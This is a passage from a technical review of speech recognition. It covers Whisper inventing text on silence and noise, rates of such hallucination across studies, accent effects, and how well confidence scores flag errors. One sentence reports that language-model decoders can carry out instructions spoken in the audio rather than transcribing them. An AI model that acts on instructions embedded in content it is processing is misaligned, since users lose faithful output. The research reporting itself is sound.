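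Moderate noise plausibly widens the gap for accents and dialects. It hides the weak consonants first, so the recogniser has to rely more on the vowels and on its predictions of the wording, which may be less reliable if the accent has different vowels or the dialect has different grammar. In very loud noise the gap should shrink again, because the recogniser fails on everyone.

CavaBench could be used to test whether the accent gap grows with noise, since every recording went through every condition. But Haq and colleagues average each accent's error rate over the conditions, and each condition's over the accents. They do report that, for every recogniser, Other British speakers had the fewest fully correct requests under most individual conditions. Their disadvantage is therefore not confined to one kind of bad recording, but this does not show whether it grows with noise.

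The two versions of Qwen3-ASR give the clearest sign that an accent can compound with another difficulty. Processing the audio in one-second chunks instead of all at once added between 1.1 and 2.6 points for three of the accent groups, but 10.8 points for Scottish speakers. The accent alone was not the problem, because the model recognised the same Scottish recordings about as well as the others when it processed each one whole. Losing context may have a similar effect to noise, since both leave the recogniser with less information, but that is an analogy, and the result comes from one model and about 23 Scottish speakers.

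## Confident transcripts of words that nobody said

When a recogniser has too little evidence about the words, its output depends largely on its design, and readers can spot some kinds of error much more easily than others.

### Four kinds of wrong output

A misheard word sounds like what the speaker said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins". A reader who finds the phrase odd can say it aloud and probably recover the original. Gibberish also resembles the sound of the speech, but it isn't language, so "Hi Monte Santesco last year" is obviously wrong even to a reader who can't tell what the bank's customer asked.

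If someone dictates "Call the surgery before nine and ask for Dr Patel" and the transcript stops at "Call the surgery before", the reader can see the omission.

A hallucination is fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the recording. One speaker in *Careless Whisper* said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this roughly correctly as "Take the bread and add butter", but then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." On a second run, it instead added an instruction about dipping sticks in egg wash.

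The other three kinds of error can also go unnoticed, depending on which words they affect. A sentence can still make sense with "sixteen" in place of "sixty", and so can an instruction that has lost its "not". But a hallucination normally reads well, because the decoder chose each word to fit the words before it. The reader also can't use it to work out what really happened, since text about a mixing bowl gives no sign that the speaker had stopped talking.

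The boundary between mishearing and invention is not sharp, and one sentence can contain both. Ginjala and colleagues report that Whisper large-v3 transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", spoken with an Indian accent, as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". "Go and see" sounds close to "grow sea", but "what happens" sounds little like "monkeys".

### How a decoder comes to invent a sentence

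Speech recognition systems can replace a spoken word with a more likely one even when the recording is clear. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) used synthetic speech to make 700 sentences with an unlikely word in place of a similar-sounding likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper made this kind of error on 153 sentences, and Qwen2-Audio, which combines Whisper's encoder with a large language model as its decoder, made it on 251. The sentences were designed to provoke mistakes, so these rates don't apply to ordinary speech. Because the two systems share an encoder, the difference between them probably comes from the decoder or its connection to the audio.

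With silence or noise, there is no speech for the expectations to compete with. If the audio $X$ says almost nothing about the words, an encoder-decoder model's choice of each token $y_i$ depends almost entirely on the text so far:

$$P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, X) \approx P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

and the decoder works as a plain text generator.

When Whisper transcribes words that nobody said, the opening word probably comes from the web captions it was trained on. These captions sometimes contain text where nobody is speaking, such as a subtitler's credit over closing music. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) suggest that training on such pairs of audio and text led Whisper to associate non-speech sounds with fluent text.

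After that, each invented word makes the next one more likely. Suppose that "thank" has a probability of only 10%, but no other opening scores higher. "You" might then have a probability of 95%, "for" 90% and "watching" 98%. Only the first word was a real guess. The average log-probability of the four words, a common measure of a decoder's confidence, is

$$\frac{\ln 0.10 + \ln 0.95 + \ln 0.90 + \ln 0.98}{4} \approx -0.62.$$

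Whisper has a built-in filter for silence. Radford and colleagues trained the model to predict a special "no speech" token for segments without speech. They found that the token's probability was not enough by itself, so the software discards a segment only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1. The invented thanks had an average log-probability of −0.62, so it would pass however high the no-speech probability was. According to Aparin and colleagues, real hallucinations often meet neither condition.

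The decoder stops when it produces an end token, which must become more probable than any further word. Sometimes the text loops instead, and each repetition makes another more likely. Ginjala and colleagues give a sentence about an unpopular officer that came out as "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". Whisper processes long recordings 30 seconds at a time and can use the previous segment's text as context for the next. This usually helps, but an invented sentence can then influence what follows.

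Some experiments on Whisper's decoder fit this account. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off individual self-attention heads, the components that relate each word to the text already written. Disabling three of the twenty heads cut the share of non-speech clips that produced text from almost 100% to 24%, but also made transcripts of real speech less accurate.

Whisper can produce words even when its decoder contains the information that nobody is talking, so mistaking noise for speech does not seem to be the cause. Glazer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the decoder's internal values, and it separated speech from non-speech perfectly at many layers. Most of the non-speech clips were ones that Whisper had turned into coherent words.

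### Why frame-by-frame models fail differently

A CTC model has no such chain, because its earlier letters do not affect the next one. It also routinely outputs nothing, since it labels many frames as blank even in continuous speech, and every pause between words trains it further to do so. An encoder-decoder model has to output nothing only when the whole transcript should be empty, which is rare in its training.

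Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of model on UrbanSound8K, which contains 8,732 short clips of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music. Whisper large-v3 produced some text for 99.97% of the clips, and a Conformer model with CTC did so for 13.52%. The two models were also trained on different data, so their designs may not account for the whole difference.

When speech is present but damaged, a CTC model can make just as many errors. Ginjala and colleagues masked 30% of each Fair-Speech recording by replacing several short pieces with silence. The word error rates were similar, at 58.9% for wav2vec 2.0, the CTC model, and 57.8% for Whisper-small, but they hid different kinds of error. Wav2vec 2.0 produced garbled spellings with hardly any repetition, whereas 86% of the 51,797 words that Whisper inserted under masking belonged to repetition loops.

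### Why training data rarely teaches silence

A model can learn to output nothing only from examples where that is the right answer. Radford and colleagues included segments without speech in Whisper's training data, but only a sample of them. Most speech datasets contain almost no such segments, because their makers cut the recordings to the parts where someone talks.

In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper over 8,000 clips from each of several collections and looked for two obvious failures: a token repeated six or more times in a row, and words transcribed where a voice activity detector found no speech. The failure rate was 54.70% for AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube clips with a lot of background noise. It was 0.41% for GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but is cut to speech, and 0.01% for a curated collection of read speech. Part of this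 contrast follows from the definition, because the second failure can hardly occur in a clip that contains only speech. For the same reason, a benchmark made of such clips can't show how often Whisper outputs words when nobody is speaking.

The gap in the data can pass from one model to another. Developers often train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, after filtering out the ones that look invented. Zolkepli argues that this removes the evidence of the fault without correcting it, because the new model never receives a clip of background music labelled with an empty transcript, so nothing in its training discourages it from writing "thank you for watching" there. The argument is plausible, but his experiments did not compare models trained with and without the filter.

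### Inventions in real interviews

The best-known measurement on real speech is *Careless Whisper*, whose first author, Koenecke, also led the 2020 comparison of Black and white speakers. The researchers took nearly 40 hours of American interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recordings of people with aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's online Whisper service twice in the spring of 2023.

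Invented text often changed from one run to the next, so the researchers compared two transcripts of each segment. A program picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human reference, and people then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments (1.4% of the total) and 312 transcripts (about 1.2% of those from the two runs). The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs, and the count excludes text in a language that nobody spoke.

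The researchers classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes.
- 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions.
- 8% imitated a video presenter, thanked an audience or gave a website.

Some belonged to more than one category. After a sentence about a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a passage that included "so he killed a number of people". Its transcript of a speaker retelling Cinderella included "Thank you for watching!" The categories describe harm the text could cause if it entered a medical or court record. The study did not look for cases where this had happened.

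Invented text appeared in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The difference remained, at 1.8% against 1.1%, between segments from speakers of similar age, gender, education and other traits. Long pauses are a likely reason. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group.

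A regression analysis found that inventions became more likely as the voiceless share of a segment rose. Its coefficient was 0.951, so going from a share of 15% to one of 41% multiplies the odds of an invention by

$$e^{0.951 \times (0.41 - 0.15)} \approx 1.28.$$

That is a moderate increase. Having aphasia raised the odds by another 44% for the same amount of pausing, although this estimate was not significant at the 5% level. Pauses therefore probably explain only part of the difference between the groups.

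By December 2023, Whisper's transcripts of only 12 of the 187 segments still contained invented text, probably because of an update to Whisper. Chance can't explain the drop, since 312 of the 374 transcripts from the first two runs had contained invented text. Transcripts of the same segments by services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev contained none, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the other services may have failed on different segments.

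Silence in a recording can cause more recognition errors for some accents than for others. Ginjala and colleagues took recordings from Common Voice and inserted a pause a quarter as long as the utterance at a random point in each. Whisper-small's error rate on African-accented English rose to 4.2 times its previous level, while its rate on Canadian English barely changed. The effect did not grow steadily with longer pauses, which suggests that it comes from a limited number of severe failures.

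Even without added silence, Whisper large-v3 inserted words into Indian-accented speech at a rate of 9.62% of the words spoken, compared with 0.96% for US accents. Most of the insertions were repetitions or grammatical filler, but about 9% of them changed the meaning. The smaller, medium-sized Whisper had an insertion rate of only 1.53% on the same Indian-accented recordings.

### Audio with no speech at all

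It is often hard to tell whether a wrong phrase is related to what the speaker said. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, avoided this problem by using recordings without speech, where any transcribed words must be invented. They collected 301,317 files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, excluding any labelled as speech, singing or music. Whisper large-v3 produced letters or numbers for 40.3% of them.

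The ten most common outputs accounted for more than half of the inventions, with "Thank you" making up 25% and "thanks for watching" another 10%. One recurring line credited subtitles to the Amara community, a group of volunteer subtitlers. Phrases like this are strong evidence that the invented text comes from the captions in Whisper's training data.

The rate of invention varied only from 31% to 49% between broad types of sound, and the length of the file mattered more. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 of the files, Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second ones and 62% of the 30-second ones. The sound also had surprisingly little influence on the words. At any length, at most 31% of the invented transcripts matched the one from the original file.

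They also added non-speech audio before or after 80 spoken sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected loops or familiar invented phrases in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added sound, 12% with ten seconds, and 45% with 30 seconds. A meeting recording that runs on after everyone has left has this kind of audio. The same mechanism may explain some of the errors that WildASR's noise gaps caused, although those gaps were much shorter.

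Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on the faint background sound of quiet rooms, on music and on other sounds. It wrote words for 61.9% of the 42 quiet-room clips, 97.0% of the 600 pieces of music and 89.9% of the 1,168 other sounds. Counting a lone full stop as output raises all three figures to 100%. There were so few quiet-room clips that each one changes that result by 2.4 percentage points, and some of the music may contain singing.

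### Why the published rates differ so widely

These studies put the rate for Whisper between about 1% and 100%, mainly because they measured different things. Three of them used the same model and the same 8,732 city sounds but still reported different rates. The third is *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026).

| Study | Recordings | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
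|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | City sounds | Any output | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | City sounds | A clip that passes Whisper's two-part filter | 96.0% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | City sounds | Output left after a filter on the no-speech probability | 76.1% |
| Zolkepli | Room tone | Any output | 100% |
| Zolkepli | Room tone | Output containing words | 61.9% |
| Barański and colleagues | Mixed sounds, noise and silence | Output containing letters or numbers | 40.3% |
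| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews | Invented text, checked by hand | 1.4% |

The filter explains much of the disagreement over the city sounds. Whisper's rule discards a clip only if both conditions hold, so it removes less than a rule that uses the no-speech probability alone. Some products have no such filter. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, software that many companies use to run models, lacks Whisper's filter settings, and he tested the model without them.

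The rates are also a poor measure of how serious the output is. More than half of the clips in the test by Wang and colleagues produced only the word "so", and 8.5% produced more than five tokens. A stray "so" in a meeting transcript is a nuisance, but a program that treats any text as a command might act on it.

The rate also depends on the recordings. On FSD50K, a collection of everyday sounds, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report a rate of 21.35% for large-v3, while Aparin and colleagues report about 75%. The lower figure may be wrong, because the paper lists exactly the same number for Whisper-small, possibly through a copying error.

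The 1.4% rate from the interviews is low mainly because nearly every segment contained speech, so it is closer to what someone transcribing conversations would experience. The higher rates apply to a microphone left on in an empty room, which picks up almost no speech. To estimate how often a product would invent words, a developer would need both kinds of rate and the share of the product's audio that contains no speech.

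### Newer recognisers

The problem is not confined to Whisper. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, a paper about whispered speech and not about OpenAI's model, assembled 1,000 difficult clips of wind, machine hum and similar sounds. They counted how often each system wrote text:

| System | Clips with text |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, trained further by the researchers | 35.5% |
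| Fun-ASR | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | 25.2% |
| The researchers' own model | 4.5% |

All of these use a language model as decoder. Qwen3-ASR was the most accurate recogniser in the bank's test of British accents, so a low word error rate on speech doesn't guarantee that a recogniser will stay silent when nobody speaks. The researchers trained their own model on recordings of pure noise, and it estimates how reliable the audio is. Its results show that a recogniser of this kind can stay silent much more often.

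The figures look better than most of those for Whisper, but the test did not include Whisper. The test also used clips chosen to provoke false transcripts. Some of them contain very faint speech under the noise, so a few of the words counted as invented may have been spoken.

Direct comparisons on damaged speech favour the newer designs. In the masking test by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper inserted 38 times as many words as recognisers with a large language model as decoder, whose insertions were almost never repetitions. On Indian-accented speech, the newer recognisers' insertions were mostly harmless, such as an extra "the" before "carnations". The Granite models, which compress the audio heavily before it reaches the decoder, did produce repetitions. This suggests that a strong language model is less dangerous when it receives detailed information about the sound.

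Other work puts more of the blame on the language model. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found that larger speech models hallucinated more and attributed this to their stronger priors about text. It reduced hallucination by adding extra connections between the decoder and the audio and a CTC component that filters out redundant frames. The two explanations are compatible, since both depend on how heavily the model weights text relative to sound. The medium-sized Whisper's results on Indian accents show that size alone is a poor predictor of hallucination.

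A decoder taken from a general-purpose language model can also fail in ways that Whisper rarely does. According to *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026), it can translate speech unintentionally, drop long stretches of it or carry out spoken instructions. Someone who dictates "summarise the last three points in one sentence" as part of a letter could instead get a fluent and possibly accurate summary that they never spoke.

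## Whether a recogniser can tell when it is wrong

A fluent transcript looks much the same whether it is right or wrong, so a warning has to come from something other than the wording. This is usually a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a word or transcript is to be right. The score helps only if it drops when the recogniser makes mistakes.

### Where confidence scores come from

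Older recognisers kept many candidate transcripts in a network called a lattice. Each candidate $W$ had a probability from the acoustic and language models. To score a word $w$, a program added up the candidates that contained it at that point in the recording $X$ and divided by the total:

$$\text{confidence}(w) = \frac{\sum_{W \text{ with } w} P(X \mid W)\,P(W)}{\sum_{W} P(X \mid W)\,P(W)}.$$

A word's posterior probability is the total probability of the candidate transcriptions that contain it at that point in the speech. Suppose a lattice gives "sixty days" a probability of 0.5, "sixteen days" 0.3 and "six days" 0.2. "Sixty" then scores 0.5, while "days", which appears in all three, scores 1.

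Encoder-decoder models such as Whisper have no lattice. Each token depends on all the text before it, so candidate transcripts that differ early never merge again. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, say that calculating word posteriors for such models takes a prohibitive amount of computation. A substitute that takes little computation is the probability the decoder gave to each token it wrote. But that probability is conditional on the text so far, so the words after an invented "thank you" can score high merely because they fit it.

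Entropy takes in the whole distribution instead of the winning token alone. If $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, it is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

and a higher value means more uncertainty. Suppose the winning token has a probability of 0.5. If a single rival holds the other half, the entropy is 0.69, and if fifty rivals hold 0.01 each, it is 2.65. The token probability is the same in both cases.

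Whether entropy or token probability is better at finding wrong words seems to depend on the model's design. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, cite earlier work in which entropy did considerably better in CTC and transducer models. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that token probability did better in an encoder-decoder model, at least before they adjusted the model's probabilities.

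### Word scores, and words that are missing

A word often consists of several tokens, so a program has to combine their scores. If a recogniser writes "Santesco" in three pieces with probabilities of 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, the minimum is 0.30 and the product is 0.26, but the average is 0.72, which hides the doubtful first piece.

In tests on four datasets, Oneață and colleagues found that the minimum and the product (computed as a sum of logarithms) worked significantly better than the average. One reason is that words with more tokens were wrong more often, and a product shrinks with every token. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a recogniser for lectures and interviews, reports the same preference with Whisper's probabilities.

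A word that the recogniser leaves out has no tokens, so it gets no score. *Accurate and Reliable Confidence Estimation...* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Mandarin. The speaker said "East Carolina University", which took nine characters. The transcript had one character wrong and another missing, so 78% were right. An ordinary confidence module gave the eight written characters an average score of 0.86. The paper's own module works with a recogniser that first estimates how many characters the sound contains. That module gave nine scores, including 0.05 for the missing character, and their average was 0.77.

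Parashar and colleagues handle the problem differently. A transducer moves past some frames without outputting anything, and any word it missed would be in those frames. Their scorer includes the skipped audio in its input and estimates how many words were missed there.

Most products don't offer this. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested nine systems in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* and had to leave 7,489 missing words out of the analysis. A recogniser that fails mainly by dropping words, as Zoom's did on whispered speech, could assign high confidence scores to every word it wrote and still omit a third of the message.

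### Calibration and ranking

Calibration depends on the values of the confidence scores, whereas ranking depends only on their order. For example, a recogniser might get six of ten words right, and give each right word 0.98 and each wrong word 0.93. Its ranking is perfect, since any cut-off between the two values separates right from wrong. But its calibration is poor, because its average confidence is 0.96 and only 60% of the words are right. A recogniser that gave all ten words 0.60 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for finding the errors.

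The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch. A program sorts the words into bins by score, finds the difference between the average score and the share of correct words in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of words in each bin. With ten bins of equal width, the first recogniser has an ECE of 0.36 and the second has 0.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right word scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first recogniser has an AUC of 1, and the second has 0.5 because every pair is a tie. If one of the first recogniser's wrong words had scored 0.99, higher than all six right words, only 18 of the 24 pairs would be in the correct order and the AUC would be 0.75.

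Some papers use "AUC" for the area under a different curve, which plots precision (the share of accepted words that are right) against recall (the share of right words that are accepted). This area depends heavily on the error rate. If 97% of the words are right, scoring them at random gives an area of about 0.97.

The equal error rate (EER) is the share of correct words a recogniser rejects when its cut-off is set so that it accepts an equal share of wrong words. At an EER of 25%, a recogniser that makes 100 errors in a 1,000-word transcript would flag 75 wrong words and 225 correct ones, so three in every four flags would be false.

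### Overconfidence and trained modules

Li and colleagues' 2020 study compared an older recogniser with an encoder-decoder model. Both had a word error rate of 7% to 8% on clean audiobooks. The researchers then kept only the utterances above a confidence cut-off, which they gradually raised. The older system's error rate fell steadily as the cut-off rose, but the encoder-decoder model's error rate rose sharply near the top of the scale because some of the transcripts with the highest confidence scores were very bad.

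Some changes that made the recogniser more accurate also made its confidence scores worse. One was label smoothing, a training method that discourages the model from putting all the probability on one token. Without it, the WER rose from 7.5% to 10.6%, but the precision-recall AUC improved from 0.976 to 0.985. Adding an external language model cut the WER to 6.8%, but normalised cross-entropy fell from 0.269 to 0.103. Normalised cross-entropy is 1 for perfect confidence scores and 0 for scores no more informative than the overall accuracy.

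Li and colleagues added a confidence module, a small network trained to predict which tokens are wrong. Its inputs are the decoder's internal state, the part of the audio the decoder is drawing on, and the token just written. The training target for each token is 1 if it matches the reference transcript and 0 if it doesn't, so if the speaker says A B C D and the recogniser writes A C C D, the targets are 1, 0, 1 and 1. They blanked out more of the audio than usual so that the recogniser would make enough mistakes for the module to learn from. The module made the model 0.4% larger and removed the jump in errors at high confidence.

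A simpler correction is temperature scaling. It divides the decoder's raw outputs $z$ by a number $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p' = \text{softmax}(z/\tau).$$

A $\tau$ above 1 flattens the distribution and lowers overconfident scores, while a $\tau$ below 1 sharpens it. The most probable token stays the same, so the transcript doesn't change. Oneață and colleagues chose $\tau$ using transcribed TED talks and tested it on other TED talks. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and averaged the probabilities over 64 runs. The table shows the AUC for detecting wrong words.

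| Word score | Unadjusted | With temperature | With temperature and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities, summed | 80.0% | 81.1% | 84.1% |
| Negative entropy, summed | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Adjusting the temperature improved the entropy score much more than the token probability score, so entropy went from being the weaker of the two to the stronger. But the method needed transcripts of the kind of speech the recogniser would be used on.

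Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* that confidence modules also depend on their training data. They trained a recogniser and its confidence modules on audiobooks, then tested them on TED talks and telephone conversations. One module scored words, and the other scored whole utterances directly. The table gives equal error rates, so lower is better.

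| Test speech | WER | Words, token probability | Words, module | Utterances, token probability | Utterances, module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 2.7% | 21.6% | 16.4% | 42.0% | 21.5% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 4.9% | 19.9% | 15.4% | 38.6% | 18.4% |
| TED talks | 9.4% | 24.1% | 18.3% | 47.7% | 23.2% |
| Telephone conversations | 28.3% | 20.2% | 18.6% | 36.6% | 28.4% |

On TED talks, which differ moderately from audiobooks, the modules cut the equal error rate by about a quarter for words and half for utterances, much as they did on audiobooks. On telephone conversations, which differ far more, the cuts shrank to 8% for words and 23% for utterances.

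Li and colleagues recovered some of it without training the modules on telephone recordings matched with human transcripts. They used the recogniser to transcribe telephone recordings, treated its output as the reference transcripts, and added a language model trained separately on human transcripts of telephone conversations. The equal error rate on telephone speech fell to 14.8% for words and 22.8% for utterances. Of the 200 telephone utterances with the highest token probabilities, 57.5% contained a mistake, compared with 17% of the 200 that the improved module scored highest.

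### Recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Commercial products still have this weakness. Kuhn and colleagues ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine systems. With hindsight, they chose the cut-off that best identified the errors in each transcript.

| System | WER | Average confidence | Flagged words that were wrong | Wrong words flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 49% | 50% | 0.80 |
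| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 46% | 36% | 0.78 |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 52% | 56% | 0.87 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 49% | 64% | 0.87 |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 48% | 54% | 0.83 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 55% | 59% | 0.86 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 54% | 41% | 0.69 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 52% | 60% | 0.84 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 41% | 50% | 0.68 |

About half of the warnings were false, and about half of the errors got no warning. A real product would do worse, because nobody can pick the best cut-off for a transcript without already having the correct text. Confidence scores from different companies are also not comparable. Whisper, Deepgram and Google all had an average confidence of 0.94, but their word error rates were 8%, 12% and 24% respectively.

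Kuhn and colleagues also asked 36 people to correct German transcripts while the audio played. The participants removed 48% of the errors when the editor underlined low-confidence words and 47% when it didn't. They couldn't replay the audio, which may have left them little time to use the underlining.

In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained a second copy of Whisper to score a finished transcript against the audio. They compared it with a conventional confidence module, training both on English recordings from Common Voice. The paper describes the module as consistently better than token probability, but the module had the lower AUC of the two on five of the nine test sets, two in English and three in other languages. The large retrained Whisper beat both methods on all nine, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.94. It also scored another company's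 transcripts better than that company's own confidence module did (0.94 against 0.86). Broad pre-training therefore seems to reduce the dependence on familiar speech, but the method requires running a second large model.

Errors are harder to detect in speech recorded across a room. Parashar and colleagues tested several scorers on meetings and dinner parties, using a current streaming transducer. They measured what share of the wrong tokens each scorer found when 70% of its warnings were correct. Entropy found 4% to 18.5%, depending on the dataset. The best trained alternative from earlier work found about a quarter in two sets of meetings and 44% in one set of dinner parties. Parashar and colleagues' own scorer found 32.5%, 39.4% and 49.4% in the same three sets. In the fourth set, also of dinner parties, it found 10%, slightly less than entropy.

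There is less evidence about recognisers built on language models. According to *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), it is still unclear whether methods for estimating uncertainty in text models work when the input is audio. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) played degraded recordings to Qwen2-Audio and asked it whether its transcript would be free of errors. It mostly answered yes, even for recordings on which its error rate was high. Including one good and one bad example in the question helped only a little.

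Javadi and colleagues then tried to sort recordings into four classes, from no errors to a WER above 30%. The average token probability picked the right class for 69% of recordings. A small classifier that used only the encoder's vectors was right for 83%, and for 80% when the speech and noise came from sources that were not in its training data. The true signal-to-noise ratio, which a real product wouldn't have, gave only 65%, because the same noise causes many more errors in some sentences than in others. As with Glazer and colleagues' classifier for non-speech, the model can contain evidence of failure that doesn't show up in its output probabilities.

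### Whether confidence falls with noise

A recogniser's confidence falls as noise increases, but often by less than its accuracy. Shi and colleagues added noise to 2,400 utterances from Mandarin meetings. The character error rate doubled from 8.5% to 17.2%, but the average confidence, scored by a trained module, fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. When they cleaned the noisy audio with a speech enhancement model, the error rate rose further, to 24.7%, but confidence fell only to 0.86.

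The most detailed measurements are for a medium-sized English Whisper model. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) mixed 400 sentences with noise that had the spectrum and rhythm of speech but contained no words. They counted a token as overconfident if it was wrong and had a probability of at least 0.7. They also trained a correction that identifies tokens that are probably overconfident and applies a temperature only to those.

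| SNR | ECE | Overconfident tokens | ECE after correction | Overconfident tokens after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.041 | 5.0% | 0.034 | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB | 0.036 | 5.0% | 0.046 | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 5.1% | 0.076 | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 8.1% | 0.052 | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 12.7% | 0.061 | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 22.4% | 0.135 | 10.2% |

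Whisper's word error rate began to climb quickly below 0 dB, but its confidence scores stayed calibrated until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB, falling roughly in step with accuracy. In the worst noise, at −18 dB, more than a fifth of all tokens were wrong but had high confidence. Few people would try to dictate in such noise, which has 63 times the power of the speech.

Good calibration in ordinary noise is only partly reassuring, because the confidence scores were mediocre at ranking correct results above errors at every noise level. Even in the mildest noise, the equal error rate was about 25%. Between −18 and −5 dB, the correction cut the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036 but lowered the equal error rate only from 28.8% to 27.8%. Between −5 and 0 dB, it doubled the ECE, probably because its training data contained only louder noise.

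Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations before the analysis, partly by discarding transcripts with a low average probability. This makes the results hard to apply to a real product. Discarding low-probability transcripts may exaggerate the recogniser's overconfidence, but removing hallucinations may hide some of the worst cases. The noise also contained no competing talker. With one, a recogniser could accurately transcribe the wrong person and have high confidence in the result.

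### Whether calibration is equal across accents

Comparisons of calibration between accents are hard to find. Haq and colleagues published error rates for three groups of British accents and one non-British group, but no confidence scores.

There is some indirect evidence that uncertainty rises with unfamiliar accents. Dossou (2023), in *Advancing African-Accented English Speech Recognition*, ran a model ten times on each recording with dropout and measured how much the ten transcripts disagreed. Adding the recordings with the most disagreement to the training data worked better than adding random ones, with error rates on clinical speech of 25.5% and 35.7% respectively. The disagreement must therefore have carried information about what the model had yet to learn. It isn't necessarily a calibrated score, though, and the experiment did not compare accents.

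Oneață and colleagues found that summed token log-probabilities had an AUC of 82% on clean audiobooks but only 65% on Common Voice, which volunteers around the world record. The two collections differ in accent, but also in microphones, rooms and sentences. Oneață and colleagues also warn against comparing confidence methods across datasets on which the recogniser makes different errors.

Accents probably cause a worse kind of overconfidence than moderate noise. Noise tends to make the sound ambiguous, which spreads probability over several words, whereas an accent can make the sound a clear match for the wrong word. "Cold" without its "d" sounds like "coal", and a recogniser that has had little training on this pronunciation is unlikely to give "coal" a low score. A dialect could increase both false acceptances and false rejections. If someone says "he a pastor", the decoder may write "he's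 a pastor" with high confidence because the standard form is so common. If it does write the words as spoken, it may give them a low score because the sequence is rare in its training text. These are predictions from how the models work, and nobody seems to have measured them.

The encoder-based classifier that did well on noise can't settle the question either. Javadi and colleagues excluded recordings that Qwen2-Audio already transcribed poorly before they added noise, so the classifier learned from failures that noise and echo had caused. It might accept a clean recording of an unfamiliar accent even when the transcript is wrong.

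An overall calibration figure can hide such a problem. Suppose that, among words with a score of 0.8, two thirds come from speakers of a common accent and are right 90% of the time, while one third come from speakers of a rarer accent and are right 60% of the time. Then

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 90\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 60\% = 80\%,$$

and the score looks perfectly calibrated. It is too low for the common accent and much too high for the rarer one.

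The nearest published comparison between groups is *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), which looked at how word confidence varied with the speaker's emotion and found that calibrating the scores made the treatment of different emotions more equal. Calibration might also help with accents, but only if the recordings used for it include enough speakers of each one. The bank's recordings would suit a first test because the speakers' accents and the correct text are known. The test would check whether words with the same score are right equally often for Scottish and southern English speakers.

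## How a recogniser can decline to transcribe

A bank's voice assistant can have good reasons not to act on a recording. The microphone may have picked up only a fan. The customer may have been talking to someone else in the room. Noise may have left the whole transcript doubtful, or a door may have slammed just as the customer named a shop. These cases need different tests and different responses:

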